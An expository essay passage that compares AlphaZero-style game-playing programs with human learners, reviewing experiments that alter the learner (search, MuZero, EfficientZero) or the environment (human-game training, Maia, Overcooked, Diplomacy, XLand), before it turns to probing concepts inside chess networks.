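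Even the pressure from rivals is only partly similar for humans and AlphaZero. A person has to deal with many individuals who have different aims, and a rival may later become an ally. In self-play, AlphaZero faces one opponent, a copy of itself with the opposite goal, so it never has to infer what another player is trying to achieve.

The absence of teaching may matter most for breadth. A child who is good at learning from others can pick up cooking, law or chess because other people have already worked out how to do these things. AlphaZero had to learn without that help, and all it could learn from its games was how to choose good moves. If the cultural hypothesis is correct, even a much harder board game would have lacked what made human intelligence general.

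Having to keep a body alive, which Karpathy stresses in his account of animals, forces a learner to pursue food, safety and rest at once and to decide which matters more at the moment. Skill also takes energy that the body needs, and in González-Forero and Gardner's model this limits how far an arms race can go. But bodily needs, cooperation and a changing world are all common among animals, and no other species does algebra. So the pressures must have acted in some unusual combination, or on an ancestor that was unusually ready to respond to them, and we can't determine which from fossils, other species and models.

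## Experiments that change the learner and keep the game

Unlike biologists, programmers can change one part of a learner, keep its environment exactly the same and train it again. When they do this with board games and video games, the results change by an amount that depends on the part and the game.

### AlphaGo Zero without its search

The simplest alteration is to remove the search and let the network choose moves alone. DeepMind measured AlphaGo Zero both ways in Elo ratings, the scale that chess and Go players use for playing strength. Only the difference between two ratings has a meaning. If a player is rated $d$ points above an opponent, the player's expected score per game is

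$$E = \frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

where a win counts 1 and a draw one half. A lead of 200 points gives 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91.

AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating was 5,185 with search and 3,055 without. Aske Plaat's textbook *Learning to Play* (2020) rounds the difference to 2,000 points. Under the Elo formula, a gap that size means the network alone would win about one game in 100,000 against the version with search. The network alone was still strong by human standards, with a rating close to the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0. *Multiple Policy Value Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2019) infers from the same data that a better-trained network could not easily replace search.

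KataGo is an open-source Go program that also learned by self-play. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimates how KataGo's strength grows with the number of continuations it simulates before each move.

| Simulations per move | Estimated rating on a human scale | Comparable human level |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,738 | Weak professional |
| 8 | 3,063 | Among the world's top 500 |
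| 512 | 4,500 | More than 600 points above the best player |

Increasing the number of simulations from 8 to 512 adds 1,437 points, or about 240 per doubling. Weaker and stronger KataGo networks gained at about the same rate. KataGo's network therefore plays within the human range by itself, and search makes the program superhuman.

Search also affects what the network learns, because the network trains on the search's choices. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) examines AlphaZero in games where it plays perfectly with search, and finds that it plays considerably worse when it samples moves from the network alone. The network's outputs can even be inconsistent: in one position it picks a winning move but estimates that the player to move will lose. The paper's explanation is that search makes exploration so efficient that the network never has to learn a good general policy.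 A modified training method called VISA-VIS also produces perfect play with search, but its network is much stronger than AlphaZero's without it. So part of AlphaZero's weakness without search comes from how it is trained.

### Four versions of the network

DeepMind also changed the network and kept the search the same. It compared a single network that predicts both moves and winners with a pair of separate networks. It also compared a plain convolutional design with a residual one, which has shortcuts that carry information past each block of layers and make deep networks easier to train. All four combinations trained on the same stored self-play games, so only the learner differed.

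According to Plaat, combining the two networks and using the residual design each added about 600 Elo points. A 600-point lead corresponds to an expected score of 97%. The combined network predicted moves slightly less accurately than the separate pair, but it made smaller errors in predicting who would win. Plaat attributes part of the gain to training on both tasks, which keeps the network from fitting either one too closely.

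The original AlphaGo received 48 grids of information about each position, including facts that people had chosen to compute, such as how many stones a move would capture. AlphaGo Zero received only the positions of the stones over recent moves and whose turn it was. It beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in the DeepMind post *AlphaGo Zero*, credit the new learning algorithm with most of the improvement, but say that the simpler input, the single network and the removal of fast random playouts also helped. We can't separate these causes using the 100–0 result, because the two programs differ in so many ways.

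The four networks are also similar, since all are convolutional and use the same search. The comparison shows that modest changes in structure can make a large difference to skill at Go, but it provides little evidence about learners that differ as much as AlphaZero and a person do.

### MuZero learns its own model

MuZero is a more drastic change, because it removes the rules from AlphaZero's look-ahead. AlphaZero used the rules there in three ways: to work out the position after each move, to exclude illegal moves, and to recognise when a game had ended. Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced all three with a model that the network learns. It has three parts:

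1. The first part turns what the program observes, such as a Go board, into a list of numbers called a hidden state.
2. The second takes a hidden state and a possible move, and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward.
3. The third takes any hidden state and returns move probabilities and an estimate of the result, as AlphaZero's network does for a board.

The search then moves from one hidden state to the next. During training, the program takes a position from a finished game, feeds in the next five moves and compares its predictions at every step with the moves the search favored, the rewards that followed and the game's result. The hidden state doesn't have to resemble a board, and it can leave out anything that doesn't help to predict rewards, results and good moves.

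MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go, with a smaller network at each step of the search. Its model also continued to work well in Go when Schrittwieser and colleagues gave it ten seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than in training. MuZero was still told which moves were legal in the actual position, though not in imagined ones, and who had won the game.

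MuZero removed AlphaZero's need for exact rules while keeping self-play, the search and the basic network design, so that need was not a deep limitation. But MuZero's model predicts a single outcome for each move, so it doesn't represent chance, and Schrittwieser and colleagues say that MuZero doesn't directly address games with hidden information, such as poker. Like AlphaZero, it trains a separate network for each game.

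Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained MuZero on 57 games for the Atari 2600, a home video game console from the 1970s. The program saw the screen and chose joystick actions. Researchers usually report Atari results on a scale that sets random play at 0% and a human tester at 100%:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{program} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

If random play earns 100 points in a game and the tester earns 1,100, a program with 2,100 points scores 200%. MuZero's median over the 57 games was 2,041%.

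Search mattered much less in these games than in Go. More simulations during play helped only a little, and the benefit stopped growing at around 100. MuZero still played well with a single simulation, which amounts to using the network's own choice. Search mattered more during training. When Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced training from search with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action directly from rewards, the program learned Ms. Pac-Man more slowly and reached a much lower final score. The effect of changing the learner therefore depends on the game, so we can't rank the parts of a learner by importance without specifying an environment.

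### How much AlphaZero starts with

DeepMind wrote that AlphaGo Zero learned *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, disagrees in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018). He treats a mind's abilities as the joint product of its experience and its built-in algorithms, knowledge and ways of representing information. A true blank slate would have almost nothing but experience.

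By this standard, AlphaGo Zero had a good deal built in, including the tree search, the convolutional design, the structure of the board, the rules and the use of Go's symmetry. Marcus adds that these were informed choices, since Fan Hui was one of the paper's seventeen authors and ten of the seventeen had worked on AlphaGo.

Marcus contrasts this with DeepMind's 2015 program for Atari games, the deep Q-network (DQN). DQN was given only the screen, the score and the possible actions, with no rules, tree search or special representation of any game. He suspects that DQN would have failed at Go. Such a failure would support his view that AlphaGo Zero owed part of its strength to its extra structure. He had no such experiment to report, but AlphaGo Zero loses 2,000 Elo points without search, which is good evidence for the same conclusion.

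A defender of AlphaZero can reply that its built-in knowledge is small and generic. Human beginners are told the rules of chess too. AlphaZero used the same search for all three games, and it did well at Go without AlphaGo Zero's use of symmetry.

Later results partly support both sides. Marcus thought it unlikely that DeepMind could match its success after removing the human knowledge. He was wrong about the rules inside the search, which MuZero removed, but MuZero kept the search itself. He also expected that one system for both Atari and board games would need more built-in machinery than either kind of program had used. MuZero did add machinery, including the part that predicts the next hidden state, but it is more general than the rules it replaced.

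Marcus and other nativists, who think that much of the mind is inborn, have long argued that children need innate machinery for handling tree structures to learn language. Marcus also takes AlphaGo's dependence on tree search as new evidence for this. However, look-ahead doesn't require a stored tree. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) tests a method that keeps no tree and instead adjusts the network as it simulates continuations of the current game. With 800 simulations per move, the method averaged only about 20 Elo points below tree search, an expected score of 47%, and both were far stronger than the network alone. The tournament's starting positions often favoured one side, which compresses such differences, so the true gap may be larger. Even so, most of the benefit came from looking ahead, and Marcus's step from board games to language looks weak.

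Like AlphaZero, a child starts with something built in, but of a different kind. Marcus draws on the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, who proposes that infants have core knowledge of objects, agents, number and places. That knowledge is useful almost everywhere, while a search that needs the exact rules of Go is useful only for Go. Marcus points out that people can play on a board of a different size, try to lose, or say whether there are more black stones than white. AlphaZero's trained player can do none of these without new training or programming.

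He also rejects the idea that evolution is just learning over a longer period. If every change over time counted as learning, he says, rock formations would be products of learning too. In his view, evolution builds prior knowledge into an organism, so appealing to evolution doesn't remove the need for that knowledge.

### Chess games in a lifetime

The most common evidence for a difference in learning ability is how slowly programs learn. Suppose a child starts chess at six and plays ten games a day until the age of 21, by which time many grandmasters already have their title:

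$$15 \times 365 \times 10 = 54{,}750 \text{ games}$$

AlphaZero's 44 million training games are about 800 times as many. That overstates the difference, because AlphaZero ended up much stronger than any grandmaster. It overtook Stockfish after four of its nine hours. If it played games at a steady rate, it had by then played

$$\frac{4}{9} \times 44 \text{ million} \approx 20 \text{ million games}$$

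or about 360 times as many as the young grandmaster. Since Stockfish was itself far stronger than any human, AlphaZero must have reached grandmaster level earlier still.

A count of games played omits the continuations AlphaZero simulated before every move, as well as the books, coaches and recorded games of earlier masters that the grandmaster learned from. Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, argue that no completely fair comparison between a person and a program at a game is possible, because the two differ in body, mind and social surroundings. They mainly discuss contests of playing strength, but their argument applies equally to comparisons of experience. We can still make the comparison fairer by choosing games that people haven't spent centuries studying.

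### People and programs at Atari

In *Human Learning in Atari* (2017), Pedro Tsividis and colleagues recorded how people improved as they learned several Atari games. People played well within minutes. Most of the best programs of the time eventually beat human scores, but they needed hundreds of hours of play for each game.

Programmers measure Atari experience in frames, the individual images on the screen. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) converts frames into playing time. The 200 million frames that DQN used for each game equal 38.5 days of nonstop play. Some later programs used 100 billion frames, or 52.7 years. The review notes that no human record could have taken that much play, since the games were less than 52.7 years old.

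Programs each given 200 million frames also differ widely in score. On the same set of Atari games, Schrittwieser and colleagues report median scores of 192%, 231% and 431% for three learners that don't plan ahead, and 731% for a version of MuZero that searches its old games again with its latest network. The spread comes from the learners, so the amount of experience alone is a poor guide to what a program could have learned.

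### Disguising what people know

People come to a new video game already expecting that ladders can be climbed and flames are dangerous. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Rachit Dubey and colleagues (2018) tested how much these expectations help by disguising a game without changing how it works. Players get no instructions and must move a robot across platforms and up ladders to reach a princess. Forty people finished the original version in just under a minute on average, using about 3,000 key presses.

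Dubey and colleagues then gave the game new textures, so that the ladders, enemies and princess no longer looked familiar. Another forty people needed about 6,500 key presses and two minutes. A learning program that seeks out situations it can't yet predict needed about 4 million actions in each version. The new textures made no difference to the program because it had no concept of a ladder in either one.

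In a longer game of the same type, Dubey and colleagues removed clues one at a time. They disguised what objects meant, made objects hard to tell from the background, and gave things of the same type different appearances. When they hid many clues at once, the average time to finish rose from about two minutes to more than twenty. General expectations mattered most. Players did worse when they couldn't tell where the objects were, or couldn't count on similar things looking alike, than when they didn't know what an object was.

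The tenfold slowdown probably understates how much people's prior knowledge helps them. Players of the disguised game still knew that games have goals, that the keys control something on the screen, and that an unexplored corner may be worth a visit. But a screen full of strange textures is tiring to look at, and fatigue rather than lost knowledge may explain some of the extra time.

### Learning Atari in two hours

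*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) introduces EfficientZero, a version of MuZero with a better learning procedure and none of this human knowledge. MuZero learns its model mainly from rewards, results and the search's choices, which provide little information when it has little experience. EfficientZero also compares the hidden state it predicted with the one it computes from the next screen, so the model learns from every moment of play, even when the score hasn't changed.

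The test allows about 400,000 frames, or roughly two hours of play, for each of 26 Atari games. The human testers had practised each game for about as long before DeepMind recorded their scores.

| Program | Frames per game | Playing time | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 20 billion | About 10.5 years | 2,041% over 57 games |
| DQN | 200 million | 38.5 days | 96% over 26 games |
| EfficientZero | 400,000 | About 2 hours | 116% over 26 games |

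EfficientZero had a higher median score than DQN after one five-hundredth as much experience. It beat the human score in 14 of the 26 games. Its mean of 190% is less informative, because a few very high scores can raise a mean. Ordinary MuZero, limited to the same two hours, reached a median of less than a quarter of the human score. The games and the amount of experience were the same, so the improvement came from the change in the learning procedure.

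Other programs, including BBF by Max Schwarzer and colleagues (2023), then reached human level on this test by different means. BBF uses a larger network and doesn't look ahead at all, so fast learning at Atari doesn't depend on MuZero's style of search. Shengjie Wang and colleagues (2024) extended EfficientZero to robot-control tasks, and EfficientZero V2 did better than DreamerV3, a leading general-purpose learner, on 50 of 66 tasks.

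### Dividing the speed gap

Dubey and colleagues' robot game allows a rough estimate of how much prior knowledge contributes to the gap between people and the program. The program needed 4 million actions and people needed 3,000, a ratio of about 1,300. The first disguise reduced this to about 600. If heavier disguise slowed people tenfold here, as it did in the longer game, the ratio would fall to about 130. The original gap is slightly more than three factors of ten, so the knowledge hidden by the heavier disguise would account for about a third of it on a logarithmic scale. The rest would include knowledge that no disguise removes and any advantages in how people learn.

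On Atari games, DQN needed about 500 times as much play as a human tester to reach a similar median score, while EfficientZero needed about as much as the tester. Engineers had given EfficientZero no knowledge of ladders or flames. By this estimate, nearly all of the 500-fold difference therefore came from an inefficient learning procedure that researchers improved within a few years.

A smaller gap remains at the start of learning. If a person plays sensibly after ten minutes and EfficientZero needs two hours, the person is about twelve times faster. Hiding familiar clues slowed Dubey's players by about the same factor, so prior knowledge could explain the whole gap. The two figures come from different games and different measures of success, so this is only a plausible guess. It still weakens the argument from chess. AlphaZero playing several hundred times as many games as a grandmaster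 doesn't establish a difference in learning ability, because engineers closed a gap of that size in Atari by changing the procedure.

Knowledge and procedure are also harder to separate than this arithmetic implies. EfficientZero starts each of the 26 games with random parameters, so nothing it learned in one game helps it in the next. People know about ladders because they learned about them elsewhere and remembered. A procedure that carries knowledge between tasks produces the head start that the estimates count as prior knowledge.

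## Experiments that keep the learner and change the environment

The other way to test whether only the pressures separate AlphaZero from people is to keep the learner and change what it learns from, whom it plays with or how many tasks it faces. Researchers have tried all three, but they usually changed the learner too, sometimes substantially, so the results don't reflect the environment alone.

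### AlphaGo Zero's network learns from people

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained two copies of AlphaGo Zero's network for three days each. One learned by self-play, and the other learned to predict moves and winners in amateur games from KGS, an online Go server. The researchers then tested both copies, and a larger network trained by self-play for 40 days, on professional games.

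| Network | Learned from | Professional moves predicted | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 blocks, 3 days | Human games | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| 20 blocks, 3 days | Self-play | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| 40 blocks, 40 days | Self-play | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The network trained on human games predicted professional moves better than the self-play network, but played worse. The self-play network was beating it within 24 hours of training. Silver and colleagues suggest that self-play may have led to a strategy "qualitatively different to human play".

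The two networks also had a lot in common. The self-play network had never seen a human game, yet it picked the professional's exact move about half the time, usually from more than a hundred legal moves. It learned much of what professionals do through self-play, given only the rules of Go.

Calling every game even would give an error of 0.25 in the last column. Silver and colleagues write that the human-trained network was better at predicting winners, but their own figures show that the self-play network was better. Self-play may not be the reason, though. When the researchers trained the other network on human games, they gave its prediction of the result only a hundredth of the usual weight, to stop it from memorising how particular games ended.

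The two three-day runs used the same network architecture but differed in most of the learning procedure. The human-trained network learned to copy one move per position, while the self-play network learned to copy the search's probabilities for all the moves. Self-play games also improve as the network does, while a collection of human games stays at the same standard throughout training.

AlphaGo Master, the program that beat top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017, learned first from human games and then by self-play. It used the same kind of network and the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero beat it by 89 games to 11, so starting from human games gave no lasting advantage. But AlphaGo Master also used hand-designed inputs and fast random playouts, and either could have weakened its play.

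### Maia imitates players of a chosen strength

In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) trained an AlphaZero-type network, Maia, to play as a person of a given strength would, mistakes included, rather than to win. They trained nine versions on games from the website Lichess, one for each band of 100 rating points from 1100 to 1900 (the site's average was 1525). Each version learned from 12 million human games. The same number of self-play games would be enough to take such a network from random moves to a superhuman level.

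McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested the versions on about 500,000 positions from each band, leaving out opening moves and any move a player made in a rush. They counted how often each program chose the move the person had played. For comparison, they tested Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that uses AlphaZero's method.

| Program | Learned from | Best match with human moves |
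|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, deepest search tested | Nothing; people wrote its rules | 41.1% |
| Leela, strongest version tested | Self-play | 46.0% |
| Maia 1100 | Players rated about 1100 | 50.8% |
| Maia 1900 | Players rated about 1900 | 52.9% |

Weakening the engines didn't make them play more like humans. Stockfish with a shallow search plays much worse, but it matched weak players no better than the full-strength version. Half-trained versions of Leela didn't resemble players of any particular level either.

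The training signal doesn't explain all of Maia's lead over Leela, because McIlroy-Young and colleagues also changed the learner. Removing the tree search raised Maia's accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, and showing the network each player's previous six moves added about 3. These effects are about as large as the 7-point lead.

Comparing the nine Maias with each other is much cleaner, because they differ only in whose games they learned from. Each version best predicted the moves of players rated at or slightly above the level it was trained on. Maia 1900 matched 52.9% of moves by players rated 1900 but only 46% by players rated 1100. Any two versions chose the same move in 65% to 79% of positions, so training on good club players instead of weak ones was enough to change between a fifth and a third of the moves.

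The type of learner also affected which moves the programs chose. Maia 1900 and the strongest Leela had learned from very different games, yet they chose the same move 63% of the time, while each agreed with Stockfish in fewer than half of the positions. An early version of Leela that had barely begun to learn agreed with Maia 1900 only 28% of the time, so having the same type of network isn't enough to produce such agreement.

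### Better imitators

Maia's successors predict human moves more accurately. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine networks with one that receives both players' ratings as an input. Averaged over weak, middling and strong players, it predicted 53.3% of their moves, against 51.4% for the best of the original versions. Its predictions were also more consistent across ratings. The probability it gave to the correct move rose steadily with the rating in 27% of positions, compared with 1% for the separate networks, as one would expect if people improve gradually.

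In the same tests, both engines matched the moves of stronger players more often. One version of Leela matched 40.5% of the moves in the lowest-rated group and 48.7% in the highest. For Stockfish, the figures were 36.9% and 44.6%. Neither engine had learned from these players, so the match probably improved because stronger players find good moves more often, and the rules of chess determine which moves are good. Like AlphaZero's rediscovery of human chess openings, this suggests that the game itself shapes skilled play.

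Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained a program called Allie on 91 million human games. Allie matched 55.7% of human moves on a test where Maia matched 51.6%. We can't attribute the gain to the additional games, because Allie was also a quite different learner from Maia, a transformer whose parameters came from the language model GPT-2. On the same test, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 matched 53.7%, although it wasn't built to play chess and had learned the game from text.

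Zhang and colleagues also let Allie look ahead, simulating an average of 50 continuations per move and more in positions where a person would think for longer. With this search and no self-play, it played about evenly against opponents rated 2500 on Lichess, the top 0.4% of the site's players. Training on human games and adding a little search can therefore match very strong human players, and AlphaZero's methods account for the playing strength beyond that level.

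Some later versions of Maia imitate a single person. *Matilda* (2026) reports that retraining Maia on one player's games improved its predictions of that player by 4 to 5 points, but only with at least 5,000 games to learn from. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) introduces a newer method that needs about 20 games. In Go, a version of KataGo's network also predicts human moves, based on the players' strength and era.

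### One design, two sets of games

*Chessformer* (May 2026) is the closest thing to a controlled comparison of human and self-play chess. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues designed a transformer that treats the 64 squares of the board as separate inputs. They trained one model, Maia-3, on human games from Lichess and another, Leela-CF, on games that Leela had already played against itself.

Maia-3 matched 57.1% of human moves, the best result so far. Leela was more than 100 Elo points stronger with Leela-CF than with an older convolutional network of similar size, and versions of Leela with the new design beat Stockfish in several computer tournaments. Almost the same network thus became either a good model of ordinary players or part of one of the strongest chess programs in the world, depending on the games used to train it.

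Unlike the two AlphaGo Zero networks, both of these models learned by copying recorded games, so the method of learning was nearly the same. Leela-CF copied the choices of an earlier Leela that had searched 600 positions per move, and didn't play against itself during training. Leela-CF is larger, with 191 million parameters to Maia-3's 79 million, and it learns from a spread of promising moves instead of a single one. Maia-3 also receives the players' ratings. These differences seem unlikely to explain such different results.

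Monroe and colleagues also found that their models became about equally strong whether they learned from self-play games by convolutional networks or by other transformers. But the learner's own design did matter, since a better way of representing the geometry of the board added 83 Elo points in small models trained on the same games.

### Knowledge that imitation can hide

A program that copies weak players plays weak moves, but its network may contain information about the board that those moves don't reflect. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Playing Dumb* with Maia-2, which can imitate players of any level when a user changes its rating input. They collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest setting and finds the best move at higher ones. They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict 172 facts about the board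 from the numbers inside the network, including whether a particular piece was under threat.

The probes were right about 96% of the time at every rating. When Maia-2 failed to respond to a threat at the beginner setting, its internal numbers usually still represented the threat. Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the last layer, which turns those numbers into a move and holds 8% of the parameters. In the lowest rating band, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%.

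Much of that rise depends on how the experiment was set up. Jiao and colleagues chose positions that Maia-2 could already solve at a high setting and trained a separate last layer for each type of threat. Each layer lost much of its advantage on other types of threat. Maia-2 had also learned from the games of players at all levels, so a network that saw only beginners' games might know less. Still, the results are a reason to be careful about judging a learner by its behaviour. A training signal can change what a network does with its knowledge while leaving most of it in place, so a program that never shows an ability in one environment may already have some of what it would need in another.

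### Cooking with a stranger

AlphaZero learned to play chess well by practising only against itself, but the same method causes problems when players have to cooperate. In the video game Overcooked, two cooks share a cramped kitchen and try to serve as many orders as they can. For each order, they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, fetch a dish and serve the soup. They can't stand in the same place, so they also have to avoid blocking each other.

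Suppose two cooks have to circle a counter, and they score 1 if they go the same way round and 0 if they collide. People go clockwise nine times out of ten. A program that practises with a copy of itself will settle on one direction, but it could be either, because both score the same. If it settles on anticlockwise, it will score 1 with its copy but average 0.1 with people. A program that practised with a model of human players would go clockwise and average 0.9 with people.

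In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah, Ho and colleagues (2019) found this pattern in a simplified version of Overcooked. They trained some agents by self-play and others with a partner that imitated recorded human play. Both used the same reinforcement learning algorithm, so the main difference was the partner. The self-play agents did very well with each other, but when paired with an imitation of a person, they did significantly worse than the agents trained with such a partner.

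The difference was smaller when Carroll and colleagues tested the agents with real people, plausibly because people adapt to a strange partner more than the imitation does. The agents trained with the imitation did better mainly because they adjusted to what the other player was doing. Self-play hadn't rewarded this, since a copy of yourself rarely does anything you need to adjust to.

Later researchers tried to prepare agents to work with people by training them with a pool of varied artificial partners. The 2023 paper *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* describes a kitchen with onions and tomatoes, where a person wants to make tomato soup. An agent trained with partners that all played for the highest score ignored this preference, added onions and spoiled the orders. The paper concludes that the pool should include partners with preferences that lower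 their scores, because people have such preferences too.

Another approach is to train partners that follow deliberately different conventions. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played with four kinds of agent. Only CoMeDi, the agent trained this way, scored better on average than an expert human partner. The evidence is thin, since the p-value was 0.045 and the test covered a single kitchen. *CooT* (2025) also changes the learner, using a transformer designed to work out a new partner's habits during play.

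### Seven players in Diplomacy

Researchers use Diplomacy to study self-play in a game that mixes rivalry and cooperation. Seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe and write their orders in secret. Players seldom make progress without help from others, but any ally may later turn on them. Researchers mostly study the "no-press" version, in which players can't send messages and have to signal their intentions through their moves.

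*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) introduces DORA, a program that learned Diplomacy by self-play with no human data. DORA was superhuman in a two-player version of the game. In the full seven-player game, results depended on who the other players were. One agent trained on human games lost badly against six copies of DORA, but one copy of DORA did no better than average against six agents trained on human games.

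This difference has a mathematical explanation. In a game such as chess, where one side's gain is always the other's loss, each side has a best result it can guarantee, and a strategy that guarantees it does so against every opponent. Self-play can therefore search for that strategy without human opponents. With seven players who can help one another, there may be many stable ways to play, and a strategy that works in one group can fail in another. DORA found a stable way to play that was very unlike how people play. Not every game with more than two players has this problem. Self-play has worked well in six-player poker, where players gain little by cooperating.

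Human games give a program access to human conventions. Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *No Press Diplomacy*, had trained an agent on more than 150,000 of them before it played against itself. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), by Anton Bakhtin and colleagues, goes further and keeps the program close to human play throughout self-play. In simplified form, the program looks for the move probabilities $\pi$ that maximise

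$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,u(a) \;-\; \lambda \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}$$

Here $u(a)$ is the program's expected payoff from move $a$, and $\tau(a)$ is the probability that a person would choose it. The second sum grows as the program's choices move away from human ones, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. The best $\pi(a)$ is proportional to $\tau(a)\,e^{u(a)/\lambda}$.

Suppose people support a neighbour 90% of the time and attack 10% of the time, and the program calculates an expected value of 0.5 for support and 0.6 for attack.

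| Price $\lambda$ | Chance that the program attacks |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 23% |
| 0.02 | 94% |

With a large penalty for departing from human play, the program plays almost like a person, and with a small one it nearly always chooses the move with the higher expected payoff. The full algorithm uses a range of penalties. Bakhtin and colleagues entered two versions of their program, Diplodocus, in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, and both averaged a higher score than every person who had played more than two games.

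Human data repaired the weakness, but it became part of the learning procedure, as a term in what the program maximised. The failures in Overcooked and Diplomacy are still poor evidence for a difference in learning ability. Which way to walk round a counter and how to signal an alliance are partly matters of custom, and a person who had practised only with copies of themselves could not discover these customs either. Bakhtin and colleagues similarly argue that a self-play program that could send free-form messages would almost certainly not end up writing in English.

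### Tools in a game of hide-and-seek

None of these changes to the training signal or the partners gave a program a second game. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a richer world makes a learner broader. They put teams of hiders and seekers into a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and ramps. They rewarded the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for spotting them, but gave no reward for using the boxes or ramps.

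The agents went through six phases of strategy, each a response to the one before. After simple chasing, the hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes. The seekers learned to use ramps to climb in, so the hiders locked the ramps away. The seekers then found a flaw in the simulated physics that let them ride on top of a box, and the hiders locked the boxes too. Self-play had produced tool use from a single simple reward, as one would predict from the theory of autocurricula.

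Baker and colleagues then tested whether what the hide-and-seek agents had learned helped them on new tasks. They trained the agents further on five tasks, such as counting objects, remembering which boxes they had already locked, and arranging boxes to match a plan. They compared these agents with agents that started from random parameters and with agents that had explored the same kind of world in search of unfamiliar situations. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both groups on three tasks. They did slightly worse than the exploring agents at counting, and they learned to build a shelter slightly more slowly than the agents that started from random parameters.

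That last result is surprising, because the hiders had practised building shelters more than anything else. A more complicated world had given the agents more skills, but these were evidently skills for winning at hide-and-seek, and only a small part of them carried over to related tasks.

### Many games for one agent

XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world from DeepMind, varies the game as well as the opponent. Software generates its landscapes and rules, so one task may be to find an object and another to keep a rival away from it. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), each agent in the final generation of training played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 landscapes.

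DeepMind then tested the agents on games it had kept out of training. They played nearly all of them reasonably well and failed completely only on a small share of tasks, which a person couldn't have done either. A single trained agent could handle new games, which no AlphaZero player can do. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that breadth can come from the environment.

"Reasonably" is relative here, because DeepMind measured each agent against the scores that other agents had achieved, and it revised this standard as training went on. An agent can do well on such a measure while playing much worse than a person would. All the unseen games also came from the same generator as the training games, with the same objects, physics and controls.

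Two years later, DeepMind compared an agent directly with people. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) introduces AdA, which was trained in a later version of XLand and gets several attempts at each task. Its parameters stay fixed during a test, so it improves by using its memory of earlier attempts. Training rewarded this because AdA kept encountering tasks whose rules it had to discover.

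People and AdA both attempted 30 new tasks that researchers had written by hand. Both improved with practice, and AdA improved at least as quickly as the people, especially over the first few attempts. Given more attempts, it raised its score on over 80% of the tasks. So a network can learn to adapt to new rules when the rules change during training. In AdA, both the training procedure and the player it produces can learn a new game.

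The comparison doesn't show that AdA generally learns as well as a person. AdA had trained only in XLand and already knew how its objects and controls worked, whereas the human players brought their knowledge from elsewhere. This gave AdA the kind of head start that people have over a program in an ordinary video game. The figures are also medians over the 30 tasks, which can hide tasks that one side never learned.

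### How much of the breadth came from the environment

AdA is a very different learner from AlphaZero. AlphaZero's search needs the exact rules and a full view of the position, and XLand provides neither, so DeepMind could not have moved AlphaZero into XLand unchanged. AdA uses a transformer with a long memory instead of tree search, and during training a separate part of the system picks tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard for it. Comparing AlphaZero in one game with AdA in a vast number of games therefore changes both the environment and the learner.

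| | One game | Very many games |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's procedure | A superhuman specialist | Can't take part without major changes |
| AdA's procedure | Probably a specialist, since nothing would reward adapting to new rules | Adapts to new games in XLand |

The AdA experiments varied some of these factors separately. Training the same kind of agent on a richer set of tasks improved its adaptation, which supports the view that the environment had been the limit. Enlarging the network or lengthening its memory also improved adaptation, even in the same environment. The experiments therefore give no reason to expect that a richer environment would have been enough for every learner.

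AdA's range is also far narrower than a person's. It sees a simulated scene, moves around in it and handles a few kinds of object. It can't read a sentence or play chess, and nothing in its training would have helped it learn either. The 30 tasks on which it kept pace with people use a tiny part of an ordinary person's abilities, and the people needed no training in XLand to attempt them.

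## What AlphaZero and human players know, and how they plan

AlphaZero and a chess master can arrive at the same move through different processes, so comparing their moves can't show whether they differ in mechanism. Researchers have therefore looked inside chess networks for the concepts that human players use and for signs of planning. Psychologists have studied human players' concepts and planning since the 1940s.

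### Reading concepts from a network

Jiao and colleagues used probes to find knowledge in Maia-2 that its moves didn't show. A probe reads a fact about the position from a layer's activations, the numbers that the layer produces as it processes the position. For king safety, a linear probe would compute

$$\hat c = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{z} + b$$

where $\mathbf{z}$ is the layer's activations and $\hat c$ is the estimated king-safety score. Researchers choose the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$ to fit known scores in one set of positions, then test the probe on another set. The network itself stays the same.

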